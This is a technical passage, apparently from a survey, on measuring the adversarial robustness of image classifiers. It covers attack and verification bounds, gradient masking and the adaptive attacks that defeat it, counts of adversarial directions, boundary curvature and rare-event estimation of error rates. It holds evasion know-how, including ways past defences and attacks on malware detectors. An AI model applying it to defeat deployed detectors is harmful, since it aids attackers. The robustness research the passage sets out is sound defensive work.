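A successful perturbation of length s proves that the boundary distance r is at most s, and anyone can check this by running the classifier on the perturbed input. If an attack fails, we can't conclude anything about r, because the search may have missed a perturbation that works.

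Biggio and Roli describe a 2013 attack by Šrndić and Laskov on a malicious-PDF detector whose decision boundary was curved. Their most aggressive strategy succeeded on only 0.025% of the malicious files, which Šrndić and Laskov attributed to the detector's complex nonlinear transformation. However, the attack was suited to linear classifiers, and gradient attacks soon evaded nonlinear detectors as well.

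*Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) found a similar gap on one MNIST network. With an ℓ∞ budget of 20 brightness steps out of 255, FGSM found an evasion for one of 10,000 test images, while the paper's own search found evasions for about 7%.

Formal verification tries to prove that no perturbation up to some length changes the classifier's answer. A proof gives a lower bound on r, while a successful attack gives an upper bound. Using both methods therefore gives a range for the true robust accuracy. In the earlier example, an attack left 550 of 1,000 test images correctly classified with no known evasion. If a verifier proved 300 of those safe, the true robust accuracy would be between 30% and 55%.

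Bastani and colleagues show how an exact proof would work for networks built from ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Each unit has two cases, both linear, so the statement "some input within ε of x gets a different label" becomes a set of linear conditions joined by "and" and "or". If no input satisfies them, the classifier is safe within ε at x. These conditions are hard to check because 100 units can have up to 2^100 combinations of cases.

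Fixing every unit in the case that applies at x makes the problem solvable, because it leaves a single linear program, which standard software solves quickly. But the program covers only the region around x where the network behaves linearly, so it can miss closer evasions elsewhere. Like any attack, it therefore gives an upper bound on r.

A verifier can simplify in the opposite direction, replacing the exact conditions with looser ones that every real evasion still satisfies. If the looser conditions have no solution, no evasion exists. If they have one, it may not correspond to any real input, so a failed proof does not show that an evasion exists.

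### When the gradient misleads the attack

Suppose the owner of the three-feature filter rounds each feature to the nearest 0.05 before scoring. A tiny change to the input now has no effect on the score, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and FGSM leaves the input unchanged. The evasion (0.25, 0.45, 0.15) still works, because rounding does not alter it. This failure of gradient attacks when adversarial examples still exist is called gradient masking.

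*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways in which defences produce obfuscated gradients. Some defences contain a step, such as rounding, that has no useful gradient. Others add randomness, so the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. Others pass the input through so many successive computations that the gradient becomes extremely small or extremely large.

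Training can also cause masking, as it does in defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the probabilities that a first network outputs. This made the second network's raw scores so large that the probabilities computed from them were very close to 0 or 1, and the gradient nearly disappeared. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) scaled the scores down before computing the gradient and made two other small changes to a standard attack. The modified attack made the network give the attacker's chosen wrong answer on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

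Athalye and colleagues list five comparisons that can expose a failing search:

| Comparison | What should happen |
|---|---|
| No limit on the perturbation | The attack succeeds on every input |
| Many steps against one step | Many steps do at least as well |
| White-box against black-box | White-box does at least as well |
| Gradient attack against random sampling | Sampling finds nothing the gradient attack missed |
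| Larger budget against smaller | Success rises |

The comparisons work because the stronger attacker has every option the weaker one has. A white-box attacker can always ignore the weights and run the black-box attack, so if the black-box attack does better, the white-box search must be faulty. With an unlimited budget, the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 is enough to do this when pixel values range from 0 to 1. The classifier must then give every image the same answer, so with ten equally common classes its robust accuracy cannot exceed 10%.

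Cinà and colleagues report a clear failure of this kind. On one defended CIFAR-10 network, the Brendel and Bethge attack succeeded on only 14.7% of images, even with no limit on the number of changed values. When the attack started from an image that the network already misclassified, it succeeded on 100% of images.

The white-box comparison shows a problem with training on FGSM examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports that such training cut one MNIST network's error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. On FGSM examples made for a different, undefended network, the trained network's error rate was 19.6%. The difference is small, but examples made for the trained network itself should cause more errors, not fewer. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes later work that found the same pattern in FGSM-trained networks and attributed it to gradient masking.

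Passing all five comparisons is weaker evidence than failing one. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although some defences that mask gradients do not show these signs. Their paper concerns defences that inject random noise into the network. In the MNIST comparison above, VFGA succeeded on 99.95% of images without a limit, so it would pass the large-budget test, but it overstated the median number of pixels an attacker needs by a factor of at least six.

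### Fitting the attack to the defence

An adaptive attack is one the evaluator designs for a particular defence. Athalye and colleagues give a method for each source of masking. If a defence rounds or compresses the input, the attack runs the real defence to get the classifier's answer but computes the gradient as if the input were unchanged. In the rounding example, this restores the gradient (−2, 1, −0.5), and FGSM succeeds again. If the defence is random, the attack averages the gradient over many random draws. If the defence uses a long chain of computation, the attack searches over different variables that produce the same inputs without the unusable gradient.

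They tried these methods on nine defences from a leading 2018 conference, whose developers all claimed that they withstood white-box attackers. Seven relied on masking, and the attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the budgets the developers had set. The other two used adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked examples generated during training. Mądry and colleagues' version kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, about 8 brightness steps.

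Designing a new attack for every defence is slow, and the result depends on the evaluator's skill. AutoAttack instead applies the same procedure to every defence. *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a combination of APGD, an automated form of PGD, and Square Attack, which can succeed where gradient masking stops APGD because it needs no gradient. RobustBench, a public leaderboard and library of defended classifiers, uses AutoAttack as its standard, so its figures are comparable across defences. But a fixed procedure isn't adapted to how each defence works, so a new defence may withstand AutoAttack and still fail against an adaptive attack.

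Guo and colleagues tested several highly ranked RobustBench networks on CIFAR-10. The best had a robust accuracy of 72.4% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and 83.8% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. A network without a defence scored 0% and 0.4% at the same budgets. The tests used 20 steps of one gradient attack, and the full AutoAttack could lower these accuracies. The results date from 2024, so they don't reflect any later progress in defences up to 2026.

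### Summarising attacks over a range of budgets

Biggio and Roli recommend plotting results against the attack budget. A fixed-budget attack requires a new search for each point on the curve. A minimum-distance attack gives the whole curve at once, because the success rate at any budget ε is the share of inputs with an estimated distance of ε or less.

Bastani and colleagues reduce the curve to two numbers. Adversarial frequency is the share of inputs whose boundary distance is at most ε. Adversarial severity is the average boundary distance of those inputs, so a smaller number is worse. Suppose five images have distances of 4, 10, 18, 25 and 60 brightness steps. At ε = 20, the frequency is 3/5 = 60% and the severity is (4 + 10 + 18)/3 = 10.7.

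The measured frequency and severity both depend on the attack. If a weak search finds a distance of 26 for the third image instead of 18, the frequency falls to 40%, which makes the classifier look safer, but the severity falls to 7, which makes it look worse. Because an attack can only overestimate distances, the measured frequency is never too high, but the measured severity can be too high or too low.

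On their MNIST network, an older attack based on the method of Szegedy and colleagues gave a frequency of 1.32%, while their linear program gave 7.15%. The choice of attack also changed which defence looked better. They retrained one copy of the network on examples from the older attack and another on examples from their own:

| Network | Frequency by the older attack | Frequency by the linear program |
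|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.32% | 7.15% |
| Retrained on the older attack's examples | 0.99% | 6.97% |
| Retrained on the linear program's examples | 1.12% | 5.03% |

Measured with the older attack, the copy trained on that attack's examples is the safest of the three classifiers. Measured with the linear program, it barely improved on the original. It had learned to resist one search method but remained open to evasions that another could find. The copy trained on the linear program's examples also does best when measured with the linear program, but its gain is more credible because it improved on the original under the older attack too.

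Guo and colleagues' adversarial hypervolume accounts for how confident the classifier remains under attack. At each budget z, the attack looks for the perturbation that most reduces the margin, here the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability of any other class. A negative margin counts as zero. The hypervolume is the area under the curve of this worst-case margin from z = 0 to z = ε, estimated from ten evenly spaced budgets. The name is misleading because the axes are budget and confidence, so the result does not measure a volume of input space.

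This measure can rank classifiers differently from robust accuracy. In an invented case with five budgets, classifier A has worst-case margins of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and classifier B has 0.3, 0.25, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1. With the budget axis scaled to run from 0 to 1, A's hypervolume is 0.4 and B's is 0.2. Yet A gives way at the full budget, while B is still correct there. Guo and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, contain real disagreements:

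| Network | Robust accuracy | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0% | 0.06 |
| Wang and colleagues' defence | 72.4% | 0.43 |
| Sehwag and colleagues' defence | 61.8% | 0.50 |
| Guo and colleagues' defence | 54.7% | 0.46 |
| The same, without artificially generated training images | 40.8% | 0.56 |

Of the four defended networks, the last has the highest hypervolume but the lowest robust accuracy. Guo and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence and recommend reporting both numbers. The problem comes from the measure itself. Multiplying all of a classifier's raw scores by ten pushes its probabilities towards 0 and 1 without changing any of its answers, so the set of successful perturbations stays the same, but the true hypervolume rises.

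Frequency, severity and hypervolume, like the curve, depend only on the worst perturbation at each distance, so they do not measure how many directions succeed.

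## Counting the independent directions that cause an error

An adversarial direction is one in which some perturbation within the budget causes an error. A count of these directions includes only those that are perpendicular to one another. Otherwise the count would usually be infinite, because tilting a successful perturbation very slightly tends to give another one. The count describes a single input and its surroundings, whereas local intrinsic dimensionality is estimated from distances to neighbouring data points.

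### How many directions fit within a budget

If the loss is linear near the input, the largest possible count has an exact formula. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, derived it from a short lemma. Let g be the input gradient, and suppose the classifier errs once the loss has risen by γ. A perturbation δ then succeeds if g·δ is at least γ. With d input numbers and an ℓ2 budget of ε, the largest number of perpendicular perturbations that all succeed is

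k = min( ⌊(ε‖g‖/γ)²⌋, d ),

where the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down.

No larger number of perpendicular perturbations is possible. A perturbation of length ε or less can raise the loss by γ only if the gradient g has a component of at least γ/ε in its direction. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of g's components along perpendicular directions add up to at most ‖g‖². So if k perpendicular perturbations each raise the loss by γ, then k(γ/ε)² ≤ ‖g‖², which rearranges to k ≤ ε²‖g‖²/γ².

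An attacker can reach the limit by rotating k perpendicular directions together until g has the same component, ‖g‖/√k, along each. A perturbation of length ε in any of these directions raises the loss by ε‖g‖/√k, which is at least γ whenever k is within the limit. Tramèr and colleagues print the ratio upside down when they apply the lemma, which would give an attacker allowed larger perturbations fewer directions.

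An invented image of four pixels shows the construction. Suppose the loss rises equally fast with each pixel, so g points along (1, 1, 1, 1), and the budget is twice the boundary distance. The formula gives k = 4, and the four directions are

(−1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, −1).

Any two of these directions are perpendicular because their dot product is zero. A perturbation along any one of them moves towards the boundary by half its length, which is just enough to reach it.

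For a flat boundary, γ/‖g‖ is the distance r to the boundary, so the count is (ε/r)². In the running example this is (0.5/0.05)² = 100 directions out of 3,072. Each of the 100 perturbations has length 0.5 and moves the input 0.05 towards the boundary. This puts the input exactly on the boundary, so the count would be 99 if perturbations had to cross it.

| Boundary distance | Adversarial directions at a budget of 0.5 |
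|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 25 |
| 0.05 | 100 |
| 0.025 | 400 |

Halving the distance to the boundary quadruples the count. If the boundary is flat, the budget and this distance fully determine the count, so it can give an evaluator new information only where a real network's boundary is not flat.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) extends the lemma to the ℓ∞ norm, using perturbations that move every input number up or down by the full budget. The four vectors above are an example, since each matches the gradient's sign on three of the four pixels. In general, a randomised construction gives k perpendicular perturbations that each have 1/√k of the largest possible overlap with the gradient's signs. If all the gradient's entries are the same size, each perturbation raises the loss by 1/√k as much as an FGSM step does, so the count is again (ε/r)², with both lengths measured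 in ℓ∞. If a few entries dominate, a perturbation might have the wrong sign on those entries, so the construction shuffles the input numbers at random to spread the gradient's weight.

### Counts on real networks

For a neural network, the rise in loss γ needed to cause an error is not known in advance. Tramèr and colleagues therefore tried several values of γ, tested the resulting perturbations on the network, and kept the value that produced the most errors. Using pairs of MNIST networks and an ℓ2 budget of 5, they counted the directions on one network and then checked how many of the same perturbations also fooled the other. They also tested random perturbations from the adversarial subspace, the space that the directions span.

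| Networks | Directions that fool the first | Of these, also fool the second | Random points that fool the first | Random points that fool the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80% | 63% |

The counts are averages, and the most vulnerable images had over 200 directions on the first fully connected network. The budget is also large, since a perturbation of length 5 spread evenly over 784 pixels changes each by 0.18 on a scale of 0 to 1. Under the flat-boundary formula, a budget of 1 would give 1/25 as many directions, or about two for the fully connected network.

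The lemma does not explain why random points succeed so often. On a flat boundary, a perturbation and its opposite cannot both succeed, so a random point in the span would fool the classifier at most half the time, and about 16% of the time in the running example. However, every mixture of the 100 directions with positive weights would succeed if scaled to the full budget. Tramèr and colleagues describe their samples only as random perturbations in the spanned space. The 99% success rate could mean that they used positive mixtures, or that the network's boundary lies close to the image on several sides.

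The count also depends heavily on how the evaluator searches. Tramèr and colleagues tried finding the best perturbation, then the best one perpendicular to it, and so on. This method found an average of 1.00 directions on a similar network, because the first perturbation was almost parallel to the gradient, so perpendicular directions had almost no gradient component. Extending Bastani and colleagues' linear program to find perpendicular perturbations gave an average of 2.58.

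The figure of 44.28 has a more serious problem. After building the perpendicular perturbations, Tramèr and colleagues clipped them to the valid pixel range, which can change their directions. On two black pixels, for example, the perpendicular perturbations (0.1, −0.1) and (0.1, 0.1) become (0.1, 0) and (0.1, 0.1), which are only 45 degrees apart. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, repeated the procedure on 100 MNIST images and found that no pair of perturbations was still exactly perpendicular. The lemma's limit applies only to perpendicular perturbations, so the MNIST counts are not reliable measurements of dimension.

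Tramèr and colleagues also ran a malware experiment, in which clipping is not an issue. Each program had 1,000 yes-or-no features, and each perturbation flipped at most ten. No two perturbations for an input flipped the same feature, so they were all perpendicular. At least one perturbation succeeded for 89% of the inputs. On average, 42 perturbations succeeded per input, and 22 of those also fooled a second network. Flipping ten random features caused no more errors than leaving the input alone. But Tramèr and colleagues did not check that the altered programs would still work as before, so an attacker may not be able to use all 42.

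A black-box attacker who prepares the attack on a substitute needs directions that the substitute shares with the target. More than half of the directions transferred between the fully connected networks, but only about one in seven did between the convolutional ones. Tramèr and colleagues attribute the sharing to how close the networks' boundaries are to each other. In one comparison, the first network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the image along the attack direction, and the second network's boundary was only 0.32 from the first's. Directions are not always shared, though. Tramèr and colleagues added an artificial pattern to two central pixels of MNIST 3s and 7s, which a quadratic classifier could use and a linear one could not. Both classifiers were still easy to fool, but the perturbations that fooled one did not fool the other.

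### Searching for the nearest boundary up to fifty times

Paiton and colleagues searched for the shortest perturbation that causes an error, then repeatedly for the shortest one perpendicular to all those already found, up to a total of 50. The search is greedy, meaning that it takes the best available direction at each step without considering later ones. It enforces the valid pixel range during the search instead of clipping afterwards, so the directions stay perpendicular.

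They ran it on 100 CIFAR-10 images, ten from each class, and found 50 directions for every image. They tested two ResNet-50 networks, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training using perturbations of size 0.5. The table gives the share of images with an evasion within an ℓ2 budget along the first, second, fifth and tenth directions. The shares come from dividing the accuracies that Paiton and colleagues report by each network's accuracy on unaltered images.

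| Training | Budget | 1st | 2nd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 46% | 34% | 17% | 12% |
| Ordinary | 0.25 | 98% | 95% | 92% | 89% |
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarial | 0.5 | 28% | 7% | 4% | 4% |
| Adversarial | 1 | 60% | 40% | 28% | 19% |
| Adversarial | 2 | 97% | 94% | 85% | 81% |

An attacker with a perturbation budget of 0.25 can evade an ordinarily trained classifier on nearly every image, and on 89% of images can do so in at least ten perpendicular directions. This is strong evidence that adversarial examples are not rare, isolated points near an image.

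Adversarial training reduces the count at any fixed budget. At a budget of 0.5, the share of images with a tenth direction falls from 100% to 4%. But the adversarially trained network gives much the same counts at a budget of 1 as the ordinary one does at 0.1, and much the same at 2 as the ordinary one does at 0.25. Adversarial training seems mainly to have moved the boundary eight to ten times further away in all ten directions, rather than leaving only a few of them exploitable. For these two networks, an evaluator could have predicted most of the drop in the count from the boundary distances alone.

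The researchers also searched between the 50 directions by picking 100 random directions within each subspace and using binary search to find where the network's answer changed. The distance to the boundary grew more slowly than the number of dimensions, and most of the growth came in the first few dimensions. The boundary was usually close between the directions too, but for some images it was much further away there. This variation was smaller for the adversarially trained network. Results were similar for a larger design, WideResNet-70, and the training method affected the distances much more than the design did.

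On a single flat boundary, this search would find only one direction, because no direction perpendicular to the first reaches the boundary. A network with ten classes and linear scores would give at most nine directions, one for each rival class. Finding 50 suggests that the boundaries are curved. An imprecise search could also explain part of the result, because if the first perturbation is slightly misaligned with the gradient, later ones can still follow part of it.

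The greedy search and the lemma can therefore give different counts. The lemma divides one gradient among as many perturbations as possible, while the greedy search removes the most dangerous direction first and then measures what is left. In the running example, the lemma gives 100 and the greedy search would give 1, so an evaluator needs to report which method they used.

As with any attack, each distance the greedy search finds is an upper bound, so the number of directions within a budget is a lower bound. The search stopped at 50 directions to save computation, so the total number is unknown.

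For the random directions, Paiton and colleagues reported a distance only where the boundary lay within the valid pixel range. This was true of at least 40% of the sampled directions for the ordinary network and at least 60% for the adversarially trained one. A distant boundary point is more likely to fall outside the range, so the reported average distances are probably too short. The problem was worse on MNIST, where most pixels are close to black or white. For the ordinary MNIST network, the boundary lay outside the valid range in 90% of sampled directions once the subspace had six dimensions. The search also found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of MNIST images.

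Another problem is that counts at large perturbation budgets can include changes that would mislead people as well as the classifier. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the changes became visible from about the 20th direction, while on the ordinary network they were still hard to see at the 50th. One perturbation of length 1.12 made a ship look like a car at first glance, so a classifier that answers "car" for that image has hardly made a mistake.

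### How the boundary bends

Curvature measures how sharply a surface bends. At a given point and in a given direction along the surface, it equals 1 divided by the radius of the circle that best matches the bend. A flat surface has a curvature of 0, and one that bends like a circle of radius 0.5 has a curvature of 2. A boundary in a space of d dimensions has d − 1 principal curvatures at each point, one for each of d − 1 perpendicular directions along it. Paiton and colleagues count a curvature as positive if the boundary bends towards the input and negative if it bends away.

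If the curvature is positive at the boundary point nearest to the input, the radius of the bend must be at least the boundary distance. If the radius were smaller, the boundary would curve closer to the input somewhere else, and this point would not be the nearest.

Paiton and colleagues measured the curvature of the decision boundary for 50 images, with ten adversarial directions each. They used networks with smooth units because a ReLU network's boundary is made of flat pieces, and curvature is undefined at the sharp edges where they meet. Every boundary point had some positive and some negative curvatures. For the ordinary network, the average curvature near adversarial examples tended to be negative.

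The boundary bent much more within the adversarial subspaces than within random ones. This may explain why Fawzi and colleagues' √(d/m) law, which assumes a nearly flat boundary, predicted attack lengths in random subspaces so well. An attacker who chooses the directions carefully encounters more curvature, so the flat-boundary formulas are less reliable for such attacks.

Adversarial training moved the boundary farther away and made it flatter, particularly within the adversarial subspaces, so the flat-boundary formulas should be more accurate for adversarially trained networks than for ordinary ones. For eight of the ten classes, it also spread the wrong labels around an image more evenly over the other classes. That variety might help an attacker who needs one particular wrong label, even though every evasion now requires a larger perturbation.

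Some older curvature measurements may be wrong. Paiton and colleagues tested two earlier formulas on a sphere of radius 1 in ten dimensions, where every principal curvature is exactly 1. One formula was off by an average of 0.1 and the other by 150, while their own was correct to within rounding error. They accept that the earlier formulas may have given correct values in the cases where those formulas were originally used.

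### Removing the directions from an attack

If a small set of directions accounts for a classifier's errors, removing those directions from an attack should make it fail. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) tests this on an MNIST network. The method finds the directions without computing an input gradient. It records how much each ReLU layer changed each value, then passes this record back to the input through the transposed weights of the earlier layers. The method is named after Householder reflections, which flip a vector across a plane and can represent what a ReLU layer does at a given input.

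Each ReLU layer gives one direction. Johnson and Rim rewrote the network's pooling layers as ReLU layers, bringing the total to seven, so the directions spanned a subspace of seven dimensions out of 784. They attacked the network with AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 10% of each image's length, removed the part of each perturbation that lay in the subspace, and tested what remained.

| What they removed from the perturbation | Attack success |
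|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.01% |
| A random subspace of seven dimensions | 25.42% |
| The seven identified directions | 9.20% |

Removing the seven identified directions cut the success rate by about two thirds. These directions clearly matter, but the comparison with random directions makes the result look stronger than it is. Seven random dimensions contain on average only 0.9% of a perturbation's squared length, so removing them was bound to have little effect. A harder test would have removed seven directions chosen by another sensible method, such as those that account for most of the variation in the gradients.

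Johnson and Rim also removed part of each finished perturbation, which left some of the budget unused, and did not rerun the attack to compensate. Suppose the boundary is flat and the subspace contains three quarters of the squared length of u, the unit vector pointing straight at the boundary. An attacker restricted to the other 777 dimensions would then need a perturbation twice as long as before, which might still be within the budget. The 9.20% is therefore a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve without the seven directions.

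Johnson and Rim also tried moving images straight along each of the seven directions. Even with steps of up to three times the AutoAttack budget, this changed a correct answer to a wrong one for only 7.79% of images, so none of the seven is a good attack by itself. The rate for random directions was 1.88%.

Testing only finished perturbations can be misleading, as an earlier experiment shows. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) made DeepFool perturbations for 2,000 ImageNet photographs and an AlexNet network that takes images 227 pixels wide. They shrank the attacked images and enlarged them again before classifying them, which removes fine detail and so prevents an attacker from using many directions.

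| Width after shrinking | Accuracy without attack | Answers changed by the original perturbations | Answers changed by perturbations ten times longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 227 pixels (no shrinking) | 57.75% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 pixels | 55.80% | 32.75% | 97.65% |
| 150 pixels | 53.50% | 35.55% | 95.65% |
| 100 pixels | 48.10% | 41.65% | 88.30% |

Shrinking images to 200 pixels lowers accuracy by only two points and appears to block two thirds of the attacks, but nearly all of them work again when the perturbations are made ten times longer, or about 2% of the image's own length. DeepFool stops just past the boundary, so losing even a small part of its original perturbation can make the attack fail. Jetley and colleagues add that an attacker can find shorter perturbations that work by searching within the directions that survive the shrinking.

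### Can a classifier do without these directions?

Jetley and colleagues argue that a network cannot be made insensitive to its adversarial directions without losing accuracy, because it uses the same directions to classify. For each class, they looked for the image directions along which the class's boundary curves most on average across many images. Their measure of curvature is approximate because it omits a step needed for the exact value. Moving many kinds of images along one of these directions caused the network to assign them to the same class. For example, adding faint diamond stripes to a picture of a deer made a CIFAR-10 network classify it as a frog.

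The researchers then measured the network's accuracy on images reduced to the part that lay in a chosen set of directions. In many cases a relatively small number of the most curved directions preserved most of the accuracy, while the same number of flat directions preserved very little. The directions most useful for classification also contained a large share of the length of DeepFool, FGSM and other perturbations. When they confined DeepFool to a subspace, it found short perturbations only if the subspace was also useful for classification.

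A simpler result from Tramèr and colleagues supports this argument. They moved each image in a set of MNIST 3s and 7s a distance of 4 in the direction from its own class's average to the other's. This reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 98.2% to 39% and a convolutional network's from 99.9% to 76%. The difference between the two averages is an obvious feature for a classifier to use, and every linear or quadratic classifier they found that did not rely on it had low accuracy on unaltered images.

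These findings apply to networks that are already trained. Retraining can change how strongly a network responds to the directions it has learned to use, and results from Paiton and colleagues' two ResNet-50 networks suggest that this lowers accuracy modestly. Adversarial training reduced the share of correctly classified test images with an evasion within a budget of 0.5 from 100% to 28%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 95.25% to 90.83%.

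Johnson and Rim trained their MNIST network with a penalty on its response along their directions and lost no accuracy. The retrained network scored 99.53% on unaltered images, compared with 99.48% for the original, and AutoAttack's success rate at the same budget fell from 28.01% to 11.06%. But their first attempts, with standard settings, had lost one to two points of accuracy, and they chose the final network from 25 random starts by its accuracy on validation images. They also point out that nearly every network scores above 99% on MNIST, which makes a loss of accuracy hard to detect.

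## Estimating what share of nearby inputs is misclassified

A count of adversarial directions leaves open how much of the space around an input leads to errors. The adversarial share, the fraction of nearby inputs that the classifier gets wrong, measures this. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, define it as a probability:

share = P( s(X) ≥ 0 ),

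where X is an input drawn at random from the chosen distribution, and s(x) is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class. The distribution might be uniform over all inputs within the budget, or it might give more weight to the changes that would do the most damage.

### The share in the running example

In the running example, a flat boundary lies 0.05 from the input. Suppose the evaluator draws perturbations uniformly from the ball allowed by the budget of 0.5. In 3,072 dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, so almost every perturbation has a length close to 0.5. That length is spread over all the directions, and the part along any single direction approximately follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of ε/√d, or 0.009. The boundary is 5.54 standard deviations away, so

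share ≈ Φ(−r√d/ε) = Φ(−5.54) ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁸,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

That is about one perturbation in 67 million. An evaluator who tries 200 million random perturbations can expect three errors and has a 5% chance of seeing none. But an attacker who follows the gradient crosses the decision boundary with a tenth of the perturbation budget. The same input has 100 adversarial directions.

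The result depends heavily on the number of input dimensions. In the table, the boundary stays at a tenth of the budget and only that number changes.

| Numbers in the input | Distance to the boundary, in standard deviations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 16% |
| 784 (MNIST) | 2.8 | 0.3% |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 5.54 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 150,528 (ImageNet) | 38.8 | below 10⁻³⁰⁰ |

The share depends just as heavily on the distribution. If the evaluator instead changes each of the 3,072 numbers independently by up to 8/255, a common ℓ∞ budget, the typical perturbation has an ℓ2 length of about 1. As long as no small group of pixels dominates the direction u, the share for the same boundary is then about 0.3%, nearly 200,000 times larger.

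Like the count of directions, the share can add to the boundary distance only where the boundary bends.

### Random noise against real networks

*How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves that the misclassified share for a flat boundary is at most ½(1 − r²/ε²)^(d/2). This limit shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions, d. In the running example it is about 10⁻⁷, roughly seven times the value above.

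They also compared attacks with noise on real networks. For three image collections they trained small networks to tell two classes apart, and for ImageNet they used two existing networks with 1,000 classes. They used a gradient attack to estimate the smallest perturbation that caused an error on each image, then tried 2,000 random perturbations from a ball with a radius several times that length. The last three columns give the share of attackable test images for which at least one of the random perturbations caused an error.

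| Images | Attack finds an evasion | Noise, 2 times the length | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| German traffic signs | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.2% | not measured | not measured | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.07% | not measured | not measured | 1.4% |

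Noise twice as long as a successful attack almost never works, so an evaluator who tests only with noise will badly underestimate what an attacker can do. But the formula for a single flat boundary exaggerates the gap and is a poor forecast for a network. At ten times the attack length on CIFAR-10, it gives each try a 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ chance of success, which means 2,000 tries would succeed on about one image in 33,000. In practice, they succeeded on two in five. The boundaries may bend, or the attack may have overestimated the distance to the boundary. On CIFAR-10, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.6 would be enough to explain the difference.

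Sutton and colleagues also added large random noise to the CIFAR-10 training images. Accuracy dropped a lot, and the networks remained about as easy to attack.

### Splitting a rare event into common ones

Plain sampling is hopeless for very small shares, so Webb and colleagues use multilevel splitting, a method from statistics for estimating the probability of rare events. It replaces one rare event with a chain of common ones. With their usual settings it works like this:

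1. Draw 10,000 inputs from the chosen distribution and compute s for each.
2. Set a level at the value of s that the top tenth of them reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 inputs again.
4. Move each copy through up to 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the neighbourhood or falls below the level. This spreads the copies over the whole region above the level.
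5. Go back to step 2 and set a higher level. Stop when the level reaches zero, where the classifier errs.

The share is the product of the fractions that passed each level:

share = P₁ × P₂ × … × P_K,

where P_k is the probability of reaching level k for an input that has already reached level k − 1. All the factors are 0.1 except the last, which can be larger because the final level is fixed at zero.

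In the running example, s rises as the input moves along u, so each level corresponds to a distance moved towards the boundary. Since 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ = 0.1⁷ × 0.15, the method needs eight levels.

| Level | Distance moved towards the boundary | Share of all perturbations that get this far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.012 | 10⁻¹ |
| 2 | 0.021 | 10⁻² |
| 3 | 0.028 | 10⁻³ |
| 4 | 0.034 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | 0.038 | 10⁻⁵ |
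| 6 | 0.043 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 7 | 0.047 | 10⁻⁷ |
| 8 | 0.050 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |

With 1,000 steps for each copy, this takes about 70 million runs of the classifier. If the copies at each level were independent, the estimate would have a standard error of about 8%. Plain sampling would need nearly 10 billion runs for the same precision.

If no evasion exists, the level never reaches zero and the method would run forever. So Webb and colleagues stop it once the running product falls below a chosen minimum, and report a share of zero. In one experiment the minimum was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹.

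One test of the method used a network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of the network's 500 safety properties could be violated. Splitting found violations of all 172, typically taking three seconds per property. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws missed eight of them and took about three minutes per property. On larger image classifiers, the two methods agreed wherever the share of misclassified inputs was large enough for plain sampling to measure, although splitting needed more random steps on the CIFAR-10 network than on the MNIST one.

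Estimating the share of misclassified inputs at several perturbation budgets can reveal changes that a single budget would hide. Webb and colleagues tracked this share while training an MNIST network to resist ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.1. At a budget of 0.2, the share fell. At 0.3, it began to rise again after about 20 passes through the data, so further training was making the network less robust to perturbations of that size.

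Splitting uses only the classifier's scores, so gradient masking does not stop it directly. However, it works only if the scores change near errors. If a small pocket of errors is surrounded by ordinary scores, splitting will not direct copies toward it. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that the distance to the nearest evasion may matter more than the share of misclassified inputs when the attacker is effective, and that evasions can occupy so little space that the estimate is zero.

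### Counting every unsafe input

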